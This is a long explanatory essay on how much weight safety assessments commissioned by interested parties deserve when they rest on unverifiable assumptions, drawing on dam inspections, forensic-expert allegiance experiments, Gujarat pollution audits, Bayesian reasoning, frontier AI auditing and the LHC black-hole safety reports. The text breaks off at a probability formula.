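# How much weight to give safety assessments that interested parties commission and that rest on unverifiable assumptions

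## What is a commissioned safety assessment, and when is an assumption unverifiable?

A commissioned safety assessment is an opinion on whether something, such as a dam, a nuclear reactor or an AI model, is safe, requested by a party that gains from a favourable answer. The compensation is usually money, but can also be access to the thing being assessed or, with AI, computing credits. Governments routinely rely on such opinions. In the United States, owners of hydroelectric dams licensed by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must arrange a safety inspection by independent consultants at least every five years, under rules dating from 1965, according to FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022).

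*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. An "assessment" involves either or both, so an opinion can count as an assessment even if it verifies very little. An audit is more demanding because a qualified party must systematically examine records, technology and claims to give assurance about them.

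### What a safety report consists of

Suppose a dam owner hires an engineer to report whether an old concrete dam can withstand a large flood. The engineer gathers observed facts by mapping the cracks and measuring the water seeping through the foundation. She takes the concrete's strength from the owner's construction records, on the assumption that the concrete in the dam matches them. Her reasoning is a stability calculation, which compares the forces pushing on the dam with its capacity to resist them. She concludes that the dam is safe.

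That conclusion can be false even if the assumption is the only error. Suppose the calculation gives the dam 1.5 times the resistance it needs, and resistance is proportional to the strength of the concrete. If the real concrete has 60 per cent of the recorded strength, the dam has only 0.9 times the resistance it needs. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out more generally, in *Probing the Improbable*, that the probability an expert calculates for a risk holds only if the argument behind it is watertight. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writing the argument out lets a reader find its premises.

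### Unchecked, party-held and untestable assumptions

The strength of the concrete is an unchecked assumption, one that the assessor could have tested but did not, perhaps because the budget was too small or the records looked reliable. Someone could still test it by drilling cores out of the dam and crushing them in a laboratory.

Her report also assumes that the owner handed over everything relevant. If a maintenance crew wrote a memo ten years ago about a void under one end of the dam, and the memo stayed in a drawer, the engineer cannot know it exists. The completeness of the file is a party-held assumption, meaning one that only the commissioning party has the information to test. The current US rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, Inspection, and Assessment by Independent Consultant* (2022), require the owner to give the consultants all the information they need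 for the inspection. This duty helps, but the consultants still cannot see what an owner withholds in breach of it. The counterpart in AI is the developer assurance, a factual statement by an AI company that an outside assessor takes as true.

For earthquakes, however, the engineer has to assume a yearly probability of a shock strong enough to break the dam, and this assumption is untestable with present methods. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that one can put to science but that science cannot answer. His examples included an earthquake that destroys Hoover Dam and a catastrophic reactor accident, for which he cited a calculated probability of about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure by observation, someone would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.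 The calculation is also open to doubt because nobody can prove that the analysts have thought of every way a reactor can fail. Weinberg also worked out that detecting a half per cent rise in the mutation rate of mice exposed to low doses of radiation, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

Assumptions can move from one class to another. If the owner refuses to allow drilling on the dam, the strength of the concrete becomes a party-held assumption. A court order to open the files may turn a party-held assumption into one that outsiders can check. Untestable assumptions change class more slowly, as experience accumulates. Weinberg noted in *Science and Its Limits* that predictions of accident rates become more reliable as the number of accidents grows. This is why road deaths are much easier to forecast than serious reactor accidents.

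An assumption is unverifiable if nobody can test it or if only the owner can. Courts, regulators and the public can't see the owner's files, so they can't check either kind. The term doesn't cover assumptions that have not been checked but that an outsider could test with enough time and money.

Unchecked assumptions can still do a lot of harm. In February 2017, the main spillway of Oroville Dam in California broke up. Water then ran over the emergency spillway for the first time, and nearly 188,000 people had to leave their homes. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), outside engineers who investigated the failure, found that geology reports had documented the poor rock under both spillways, but every later review had described it as good. The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, had looked into the emergency spillway in 2005 after outside groups questioned its safety.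 Its memorandum, reproduced in the FERC After Action Panel's *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes* (2018), drew on the department's own files and concluded that the structure stood on "bedrock that will not erode". In 2017, water only 1.6 feet deep flowed over the emergency spillway and rapidly eroded the hillside.

In 2014 a review team identified essentially the failure that happened to the main spillway three years later, but ruled it out, mainly because its members judged the rock to be non-erodible. According to the Independent Forensic Team, the owner's opinions during the review session appear to have "heavily influenced" that judgement, and nobody had searched the geological records diligently enough to find the drilling logs that contradicted it. The spillway's concrete was also badly designed, and the investigators declined to blame any one party. They also noticed that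 the five-yearly reviews tended to concentrate on what had changed since the previous one. A premise that nobody checked at the start could therefore go unchecked indefinitely. FERC has since tightened its rules. In the fuller of its two types of inspection, consultants must now evaluate the assumptions in earlier analyses, redo calculations where necessary, and recommend new analyses where they cannot review the old ones.

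### Four ways of depending on a client

The most familiar form of dependence is the fee, which the owner pays to the engineer. Even after she has been paid, the engineer may want the next inspection in five years' time, or work on the owner's other dams. She also depends on the owner for access, because she can't write a report without drawings, gauge readings and permission to enter the structure. Finally, the contract may let the owner control publication. The owner could then commission three reports and release only one, even if all three engineers were honest.

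Rules that limit one kind of dependence on the owner can leave others in place. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an independent dam consultant must be a licensed engineer with ten years' relevant experience who is not the owner's employee, has not been one within the past two years, and has not previously acted as the owner's agent. None of these conditions concerns the fee. The regulator also approves the team in advance, no member may review his or her own earlier work, and the responsible consultants must declare that they reached their conclusions independently of the owner. Consultants can still depend on the owner for access to information. Those who assessed Oroville Dam after the incident worked from field inspections and risk workshops, but also from documents and briefings that the owner supplied. The owner, the California Department of Water Resources (2021), then wrote the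 public summary of their findings. This is not evidence of distortion, but people who rely on the summary are reading the consultants' conclusions in the owner's words.

An assessor may also be heavily dependent without taking a fee. Brundage and colleagues report that when AI developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The remedies they propose include new ways of paying auditors, standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. How far payment shifts an expert's conclusions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ across the four kinds of dependence.

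### What courts and regulators do with a report

Suppose that people who live below the dam sue, and the owner produces the engineer's report. The report is admissible if the court may consider it at all, and its weight is how much it should then influence the decision-maker. A judge can admit the report and still give it very little weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* makes the same distinction between the conditions for receiving evidence and the strength of that evidence once received.

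One way to measure how much weight a report deserves is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the dam is safe divided by its probability if the dam is unsafe. If nine in ten safe dams and three in ten unsafe dams would get a favourable report, the ratio is three. If an engineer passes every dam, the ratio is one, and her report should not change anyone's estimate of whether the dam is safe.

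Evidence is sufficient if, taken as a whole, it meets the standard that the law sets for the decision. The burden of proof determines who loses if it does not. In a civil suit the residents, as claimants, would normally have to prove the danger. If the case depends on the earthquake assumption and the evidence leaves that open, they lose and the reservoir stays full. If the same report goes to a licensing authority that must be satisfied that the dam is safe, the owner loses. American reactor licensing worked this second way when Weinberg described it in 1972. The licensing board had to find "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety before it granted a permit. When the decisive assumption is untestable, more evidence may never settle the matter, and the burden of proof can end up deciding the case.

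Courts and regulators also differ in whom they hear. A court usually hears two sides, so the residents' lawyer can cross-examine the engineer about the concrete and call another engineer to contradict her. A regulator often hears only one applicant. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyzes when this matters for decision-makers who receive verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts are relevant and what the interested party wants may not need a second party. For a less sophisticated or less informed one, competition between parties is not generally enough to bring out everything relevant, though it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

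A lone applicant can be enough because an owner with good core samples would show them. A regulator who hears nothing about cores can therefore infer that the results were bad or that nobody drilled. Economists call this kind of inference scepticism. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, shows that a receiver becomes more sceptical when he expects the sender to hold more evidence. The inference is weaker for party-held assumptions, because a regulator with no reason to think that the maintenance memo exists will not notice that it is missing. For untestable assumptions the inference fails altogether, because the owner has no test result to withhold.

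Courts also differ from regulators in timing, because they mostly deal with finished events. Weinberg remarks in *Science and Its Limits* that science can often analyse a rare event afterwards but has great difficulty predicting one. Once the hillside at Oroville had eroded in February 2017, nobody needed an expert to predict whether it would. But in a pollution case, a judge may face much the same difficulty as a regulator, since the dispute is about whether the exposure caused the illness. A judge must also make a prediction when residents ask for a reservoir to be drained before anything has gone wrong.

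Regulators have technical staff who can make up for the lack of an opponent, but how well they do so was already disputed in 1972. Weinberg cites the law professor Harold Green, who argued that the public's representatives at reactor hearings were usually less well informed than the applicant, and that the regulator's staff took the applicant's side. Weinberg, who ran a government nuclear laboratory and was not a disinterested observer, answered that many applicants found the staff's reviews painstaking and distressingly slow.

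### Why the two defects are worse together

A conflict of interest is a defect in the assessor's position and an unverifiable premise is a defect in the argument, so either can occur without the other. A professor with no ties to the owner still has to assume some figure for the earthquake. An engineer on the owner's payroll might drill the cores, publish the results and leave the samples for anyone to retest.

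The certification of the mining-waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil may be an example of a commissioned assessment that did not depend much on unverifiable assumptions. A subsidiary of the German certification company TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable four months before it collapsed in January 2019, killing 272 people, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human-rights organisation that follows the case. TÜV SÜD's employees had noted during an inspection that the dam did not reach the necessary stability factors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*. If this account is right, engineers could test the dam's stability and had done so. The company denies the plaintiffs' allegation that it shares responsibility for the disaster. Criminal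 hearings in Brazil, involving four TÜV SÜD employees and eleven former directors, managers and engineers of the mine's owner, Vale, will run until May 2027 (Agência Brasil, 2026).

When an interested party commissions an assessment that rests on unverifiable assumptions, each problem makes the other harder to deal with. An inspection can reveal that an engineer misreported a crack, but no check can catch an engineer who chooses the lower of two defensible earthquake rates, so pressure from a client would probably affect the choice of rate.

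A client can influence an assessment without putting any pressure on the assessor. Suppose five competent engineers honestly disagree about the yearly chance of an earthquake that would break the dam, with estimates ranging from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand. The owner has read their earlier reports and hires the most optimistic. She writes what she believes, and a second engineer who checks her calculations finds no errors. But by choosing her, the owner chose the assumption that determines her conclusion. When assumptions are party-held, the owner can influence the result more directly, by deciding which documents go into the file. In court, the residents could hire the most pessimistic engineer. A regulator with a single applicant will see only one estimate of the earthquake risk unless its own staff look for the others.

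## How much does it matter who commissioned the assessment?

Clients usually choose their experts, so when an expert agrees with her client, it is hard to tell whether the client influenced her or picked someone who already agreed. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a study of 23 sexual-violence trials in Texas, in which the prosecution's experts gave offenders much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts did, by about one standard deviation. Either explanation would fit this gap.

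### The same files for different clients

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the client did not choose the expert. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the defence and others into believing they were working for the prosecution. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts, most of them experienced in this work, received two days' free training and returned a few weeks later to score four real cases for $400. Before scoring, each met an actor playing the prosecutor or the defence lawyer, who made mildly slanted remarks and hinted at more paid work.

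Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to assign higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

The size of the gap depended on the instrument. Short, who counts 99 experts rather than 108, reports statistically significant differences of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations on a psychopathy checklist that leaves much to the clinician's judgement. On the Static-99R, a more standardised scale for predicting reoffending, the differences ranged from 0.14 to 0.42 and were not significant. Short also describes an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which 25 experts read a police interview with a child. The experts leaned towards their client especially when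 the interview was not blatantly flawed. Both results suggest that a client has more influence where the expert has more room for judgement, such as when an engineer chooses an earthquake rate.

The size of the fee cannot explain what Murrie and colleagues found, because both groups worked on the same terms. The groups differed in which side they were on, what the lawyer said to them, and the prospect of more work from that side. The experiment had no neutral client, so it measured the difference between the two partisan groups but not how far either was from an impartial assessment.

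A later experiment included a neutral client and found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous case of suspected child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly by client (p = 0.060). The evidence they chose as most compelling did differ, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the child's account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers, but neither group differed significantly from those working for the court.

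This partial failure to replicate is only weak evidence against an allegiance effect. The participants earned vouchers worth five or seven euros, more than half were still studying, and the researchers recruited fewer than the 206 people they had planned for. German experts must also rule out every alternative explanation before they call a statement credible, which may have kept all the ratings low. Otzipka and Volbert report that two earlier teams got opposite results using the same case materials and letters from fictitious clients. Allegiance to the client seems real, but its size is uncertain, and an online exercise is a poor guide to how experts behave when their livelihood depends on repeat business.

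Simple remedies have had little measurable effect so far. Otzipka and Volbert had half their participants compare rival hypotheses in a structured matrix, which made no significant difference. Short told some participants about an expert witness's duties, and this did not reduce their alignment with the side that had hired them. However, her experiment had 38 participants and could easily have missed a moderate effect. These results give some reason to doubt that requiring dam consultants to declare their independence changes much.

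### When polluters hire their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure emissions. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and risked losing their licence for inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often did not take all the readings.

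The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half of the plants effectively stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these "backchecks" also earned more.

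Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in boiler smoke. The backchecks found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the backcheck readings. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed plants, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Honesty depended more on the terms of the job than on the character of the firm. At the reformed plants, 39 per cent of particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the backchecks, so some misreporting continued.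 The reformed plants also polluted less, and almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which stood to lose the most from an accurate report.

Auditors misreported this quantity even though anyone with the right equipment could measure it. The remedy relied on someone else measuring it again, which no college could have done for an earthquake probability.

### Can the effect of the fee be isolated?

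The Gujarat experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package because their sample was too small to test each one separately. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still picks her, the plant will look for a lenient one. If pay rises and nobody checks the work, the auditor can keep the extra money without doing better audits. The closest they come to separate evidence is on the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the others. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

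Medical research offers far more data, though the comparisons are less controlled. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. For harms, they had only four papers, and the confidence interval (0.64 to 2.93) is too wide to show whether industry-sponsored studies differed from the others. The literature search ended in 2015.

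Sponsors were not assigned to these studies at random. Companies may fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, and if so, some of the difference is not bias. That is a weaker explanation for Cochrane's finding that conclusions agreed less often with the studies' own results in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). A better drug would improve both the results and the conclusions, so this gap suggests that some authors wrote more favourably than their data allowed.

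Credit ratings provide a closer test of whether it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies being rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the company plausibly had more business at stake. But the agencies may also have differed in other ways, such as their methods or staff.

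So none of these studies isolates the effect of the fee. This matters a great deal to anyone designing a reform, because paying assessors from a common fund could achieve little if the company still chooses them. It matters less to someone reading a single report, because the assessor usually depends on the client in all of these ways at once.

### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks, before reading any report, that a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. When a report arrives, she should use Bayes' rule and multiply these odds by the report's likelihood ratio.

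In a hypothetical case, a regulator starts with a 20 per cent chance that a system is unsafe, so the odds that it is safe are 4 to 1. An independent assessor clears 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Her clearance has a likelihood ratio of 95/20, or 4.75, which raises the odds to 19 to 1 and cuts the chance that the system is unsafe to 5 per cent. A commissioned assessor is more lenient and clears 98 per cent of safe systems and 60 per cent of unsafe ones. His clearance has a likelihood ratio of 98/60, or about 1.63, which raises the odds only to about 6.5 to 1 and cuts the chance that the system is unsafe to about 13 per cent.

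| Source of the verdict | Clears a safe system | Clears an unsafe system | Probability of safety after a clearance | Probability of safety after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessor | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Commissioned assessor | 98% | 60% | 87% | 17% |

These rates are invented, but they look reasonable given the Gujarat figures. Under the old system, about 56 per cent of the backchecked readings met the limits, while auditors reported compliance for about 84 per cent. If the auditors passed every compliant reading, they must have passed about 65 per cent of the violations, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.5. The same calculation for the reformed plants gives a false pass rate of about 14 per cent and a ratio of about 7. Both ratios would be lower if auditors failed some compliant readings. The figures come from pollution audits in one Indian state, and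 nobody has measured the equivalent rates for dams or AI systems.

A refusal to clear a system counts for more when it comes from a commissioned assessor, because someone who refuses a client he would like to please has probably seen something serious. The independent assessor refuses to clear 5 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. She is therefore 16 times as likely to refuse an unsafe system as a safe one, and her refusal lowers the probability of safety from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. The commissioned assessor refuses only 2 per cent of safe systems and 40 per cent of unsafe ones. He is 20 times as likely to refuse an unsafe system as a safe one, and his refusal lowers the probability to about 17 per cent.

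The difference is small, and it depends on the assessor being lenient but not careless. If he refused 3 per cent of safe systems, perhaps through sloppy work, his refusal would leave the probability at 23 per cent, and the independent assessor's refusal would be more informative.

### Choosing among reports and among assessors

The client could instead commission three reports from equally lenient assessors whose errors are independent, and publish one favourable report. An unsafe system fails all three assessments with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so the client obtains at least one clearance for it 93.6 per cent of the time. A safe system practically always gets at least one. The likelihood ratio of the published report therefore falls to about 1.07, which raises the regulator's confidence that the system is safe from 80 per cent to 81.

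The damage comes from the client's freedom to withhold reports, not from any increase in the three assessors' bias, and it would be severe even with good assessors. If the client commissioned three reports from independent assessors of the kind described above and published one clearance, the regulator could be only 89 per cent confident, barely more than after a single report from the lenient assessor.

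A regulator who saw all three of the lenient assessors' reports would be much better informed. Three clearances would make her almost 95 per cent confident of safety. Two clearances and a refusal would make her 35 per cent confident, and one clearance and two refusals less than 2 per cent. If the client publishes only one clearance, she can't tell which of these three cases she is in. To judge what that clearance is worth, she has to ask how many assessments the client commissioned, as well as who paid for them.

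This example depends heavily on the assumption that the assessors' errors are independent. If all three assessors relied on the same incomplete file from the owner, they would tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case where they always agree, the client gains nothing by commissioning more than one report, and the figure for a published clearance returns to 87 per cent. The regulator would then also learn nothing from seeing the other two reports.

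A client can get much the same advantage by choosing the assessor instead of the report. A dam owner who hires the most optimistic engineer available will have no unfavourable report to disclose. Experts also choose which clients they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for any of the prosecution, the defence and the court, and a fifth would refuse all three. Nobody would work only for the prosecution, but 9 per cent would work only for the defence, or only for the defence and the court. This group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone.

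Neal's survey covers only what psychologists said they would do, in one unusually divisive field. Most were no more willing to work for one side than the other. But a client needs only one sympathetic expert, so even a small group with firm views can supply a large share of the reports. Unlike disclosure rules, random assignment, as in Gujarat, solves this problem because the client no longer chooses the assessor.

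### When silence is bad news

Companies can also publish nothing, and economists have worked out how far a regulator can treat that silence as bad news. Suppose dam owners' test results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each owner can show or withhold a result but cannot falsify it. If regulators treat silent owners as average, at 50, every owner with a higher score will show it. The silent owners now average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only the owners with the worst results stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and economists now call the process unravelling.

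How much the regulator can infer from silence depends on whether she knows that a result exists. In the example of the lenient assessor, if she knows that the client commissioned one report and would have published a clearance, silence amounts to a refusal, and the probability of safety falls to 17 per cent. If she knows that the client commissioned three, it falls to about 0.05 per cent. But if she knows only that half of all companies commission a report, and that safe and unsafe ones do so equally often, the probability after silence is still 74 per cent. If one company in ten does, it is 79 per cent. A public register of assessments, with an entry made before the work begins, would make silence much more informative.

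The argument also weakens when companies have other reasons to keep quiet. A report on a dam's weak points could help a saboteur, and a report on a factory may contain trade secrets. A small company may think publication isn't worth the cost. Owners can also avoid bad news by never ordering the test, and a regulator should hold this against them only if the test was cheap enough that an owner confident of passing would have ordered it. If a company is allowed to withdraw from an AI assessment without announcing it, outsiders might not know that it is keeping quiet about anything.

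In Gujarat, a missing audit does seem to have been a sign of heavy pollution, though an unreliable one. Between a quarter and just over a third of the plants under the old system filed no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for it. Some had shut down or changed their products, and others disputed that the rules applied to them. However, the effect of the reforms on pollution was smaller, and no longer significant, among plants that had filed audits. Duflo and colleagues take this as support for the idea that especially dirty plants under the old system tended not to file. The regulator's penalties help to explain why, since it reserved the harshest for extreme violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit received a closure notice or lost their power supply over 70 per cent of the time. A plant with a terrible report therefore had reason not to file it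 if the regulator punished such reports more reliably than missing ones.

### Is it unfair to discount a report because of its funder?

Logic textbooks warn against ad hominem arguments, which attack the speaker instead of the claim. If an engineer's stability calculation is correct, it is correct no matter who paid for it. Judges hear the same argument when a litigant relies on research it funded.

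The objection is right about anything the reader can check. Someone who has redone the calculation and found no error doesn't need to know who paid the engineer. But the reader has to take other parts of the report on trust, such as the completeness of the owner's file or the choice of earthquake rate. For those parts the reader is relying on the engineer's word, so the reliability of people in her circumstances is evidence about whether what she reports is true.

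A commissioned assessment can deserve less weight even when the assessor is honest. Murrie remarks in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively, and the experts in his experiment may well have believed it too. If a client picks the most optimistic of five honest engineers, there is no misconduct, but the report still deserves less weight than one from an engineer drawn at random.

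Readers who check only a study's methods may miss the effect of its funding. Cochrane's reviewers found that industry-sponsored studies had more favourable results than other studies. Yet they found no difference in how researchers randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. Unless the sponsors' drugs really were better, which the review cannot exclude, the usual checks on methods miss whatever causes the difference in results.

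The objection still limits how far we should discount a commissioned assessment. A funder's interest does not make a conclusion false, and even the lenient assessor's clearance raises the probability of safety from 80 to 87 per cent, so it would be a mistake to treat that clearance as worthless or as a sign of danger. The same discount applies to an expert hired by the residents below the dam, who also have an interest in the answer.

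Averages can also be unfair to individuals. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in the corrupted Gujarat market, so auditors there differed. An assessor whose past readings have held up in backchecks deserves to be judged on that record rather than on the average for her trade. But the record is at best an indirect guide to her judgement on a question nobody can test.

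## What is a reassuring conclusion worth when a premise cannot be checked?

Between 1999 and 2008, two physics laboratories commissioned reports on whether their own particle colliders could destroy the Earth. These machines accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, was building the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The reports all concluded that the machines were safe, but some of their premises concerned physics that nobody had ever observed.

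Critics raised several possible disasters, but the dispute over the LHC was mainly about whether a collision would create a microscopic black hole, an object whose gravity lets nothing escape, which would settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it. The physicists' reasons for dismissing this danger changed twice in nine years.

### Three arguments against the black hole

The American law professor Eric Johnson, a critic of CERN, wrote the most detailed history of the dispute, *The Black Hole Case* (2009). In 1999, four physicists appointed by Brookhaven's director found by a rough calculation that RHIC's collisions were far too weak to create a black hole. They called a collider powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future.

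The calculation behind the 1999 assurance assumed that space has only three dimensions, which hardly anyone would have thought to question. But in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that if space also has tiny hidden dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances. Steven Giddings, one of the theorists, suggested that the LHC might then produce a black hole every second. Johnson (2017), in the chapter *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, calls the assurance "substantially mistaken". That goes too far, because nobody knew whether the extra dimensions existed. The theorists had shown that the assurance depended on an untestable assumption.

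CERN's director-general then asked six scientists, five from outside the laboratory, to study the LHC. In 2003 they accepted that the collider would make black holes if the new theories were right. They argued that the black holes would evaporate almost at once by giving off radiation that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974. Nobody had observed this radiation either. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the theory behind it, wrote with a colleague that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". He later told the *New York Times* that CERN's critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

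In 2007 CERN set up a panel called the LHC Safety Assessment Group. One of its members, Michelangelo Mangano, worked with Giddings on a long paper that assumed, for the sake of argument, that black holes do not evaporate. They first calculated how fast a black hole would grow. If space and time together have seven or more dimensions, it would take billions of years to threaten the Earth, and by then the Sun would probably have swallowed the planet. With only five dimensions, it might take as little as 300,000 years, which Giddings and Mangano thought too short to be reassuring.

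For the faster cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike stars and planets with more energy than the LHC can produce. If such collisions could make dangerous black holes, they should already have destroyed objects that astronomers can still see. The Earth's survival is not enough to prove this, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the planet, whereas the LHC's beams meet head-on, so their momentum largely cancels and a black hole could stay behind. Giddings and Mangano therefore needed stars dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields can slow incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. By Johnson's reading, the argument finally rested on eight white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

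| Year | Why the physicists saw no danger | Premise the argument needed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Colliders are too weak to make black holes | Space has no hidden dimensions that strengthen gravity | Theorists proposed in 2001 that it might |
| 2003 | Black holes would evaporate at once | Hawking radiation exists | Unruh and a colleague called this an open question in 2004 |
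| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly, or would already have destroyed certain stars | The growth model is adequate, and eight white dwarfs would have trapped black holes | An astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, disputed both in 2008 |

Johnson says CERN abandoned the evaporation argument once it looked weak. But according to Ord and colleagues, who used the collider reports as their test case, Giddings and Mangano's 2008 work kept rapid evaporation as the first of three safeguards. The second was the argument that a stable black hole could pass harmlessly through the Earth only if it shed its electric charge, which present physics suggests it could not do. The third, the calculations about growth and white dwarfs, was needed only if both of these arguments failed. The accounts may differ because Johnson is mainly describing the safety group's report, while Ord and colleagues are mainly describing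 the longer paper on which the group relied.

The 2008 argument was better than its predecessors because it relied less on untestable assumptions. It used measurements of white dwarfs, which astronomers can repeat, while the earlier arguments depended on Hawking radiation, which nobody could observe. Johnson points out that the data for five of the eight stars came from a single 2007 paper, whose authors could hardly have known that anyone would use their measurements to judge the safety of a collider. That is a reason to repeat the measurements, which outsiders could do, but the model of how a black hole grows was harder to check.

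Plaga attacked that model within weeks. He argued that black holes might behave differently, in a way that would spare white dwarfs but not the Earth, and that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had considered might pass through the stars. Giddings and Mangano replied within 19 days, accusing him of using a formula inconsistently, but according to Johnson they never answered the point about size. Plaga had taken his alternative model from two physicists, Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms. In 2009 Casadio and Harms published a paper with a colleague arguing against the possibility of a catastrophe at the LHC, which weakens the objection Plaga based on their work.

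The assessors became less independent as the collider's switch-on approached. Johnson says all five members of the 2008 group belonged to CERN's theory division, but the science journalist Cartlidge (2010), in *Law and the end of the world*, counts one outsider. A later version of the group's report dropped one member's CERN affiliation, which may explain the difference. Giddings was not on CERN's staff when he wrote the paper, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post.

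The conclusion was also stated more confidently as it moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The safety group, relying on their work, wrote of "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then described the group's report as "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger. The committee had no new evidence to justify going further than Giddings and Mangano. According to Johnson, CERN's chief scientific officer told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to say the probability was zero rather than very small. Anyone who read only the committee's summary would have received more reassurance than Giddings and Mangano had offered.

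### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues offer a way to think about what such a conclusion is worth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The physicists can estimate P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. The public needs to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound. By the ordinary rules of probability,

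P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

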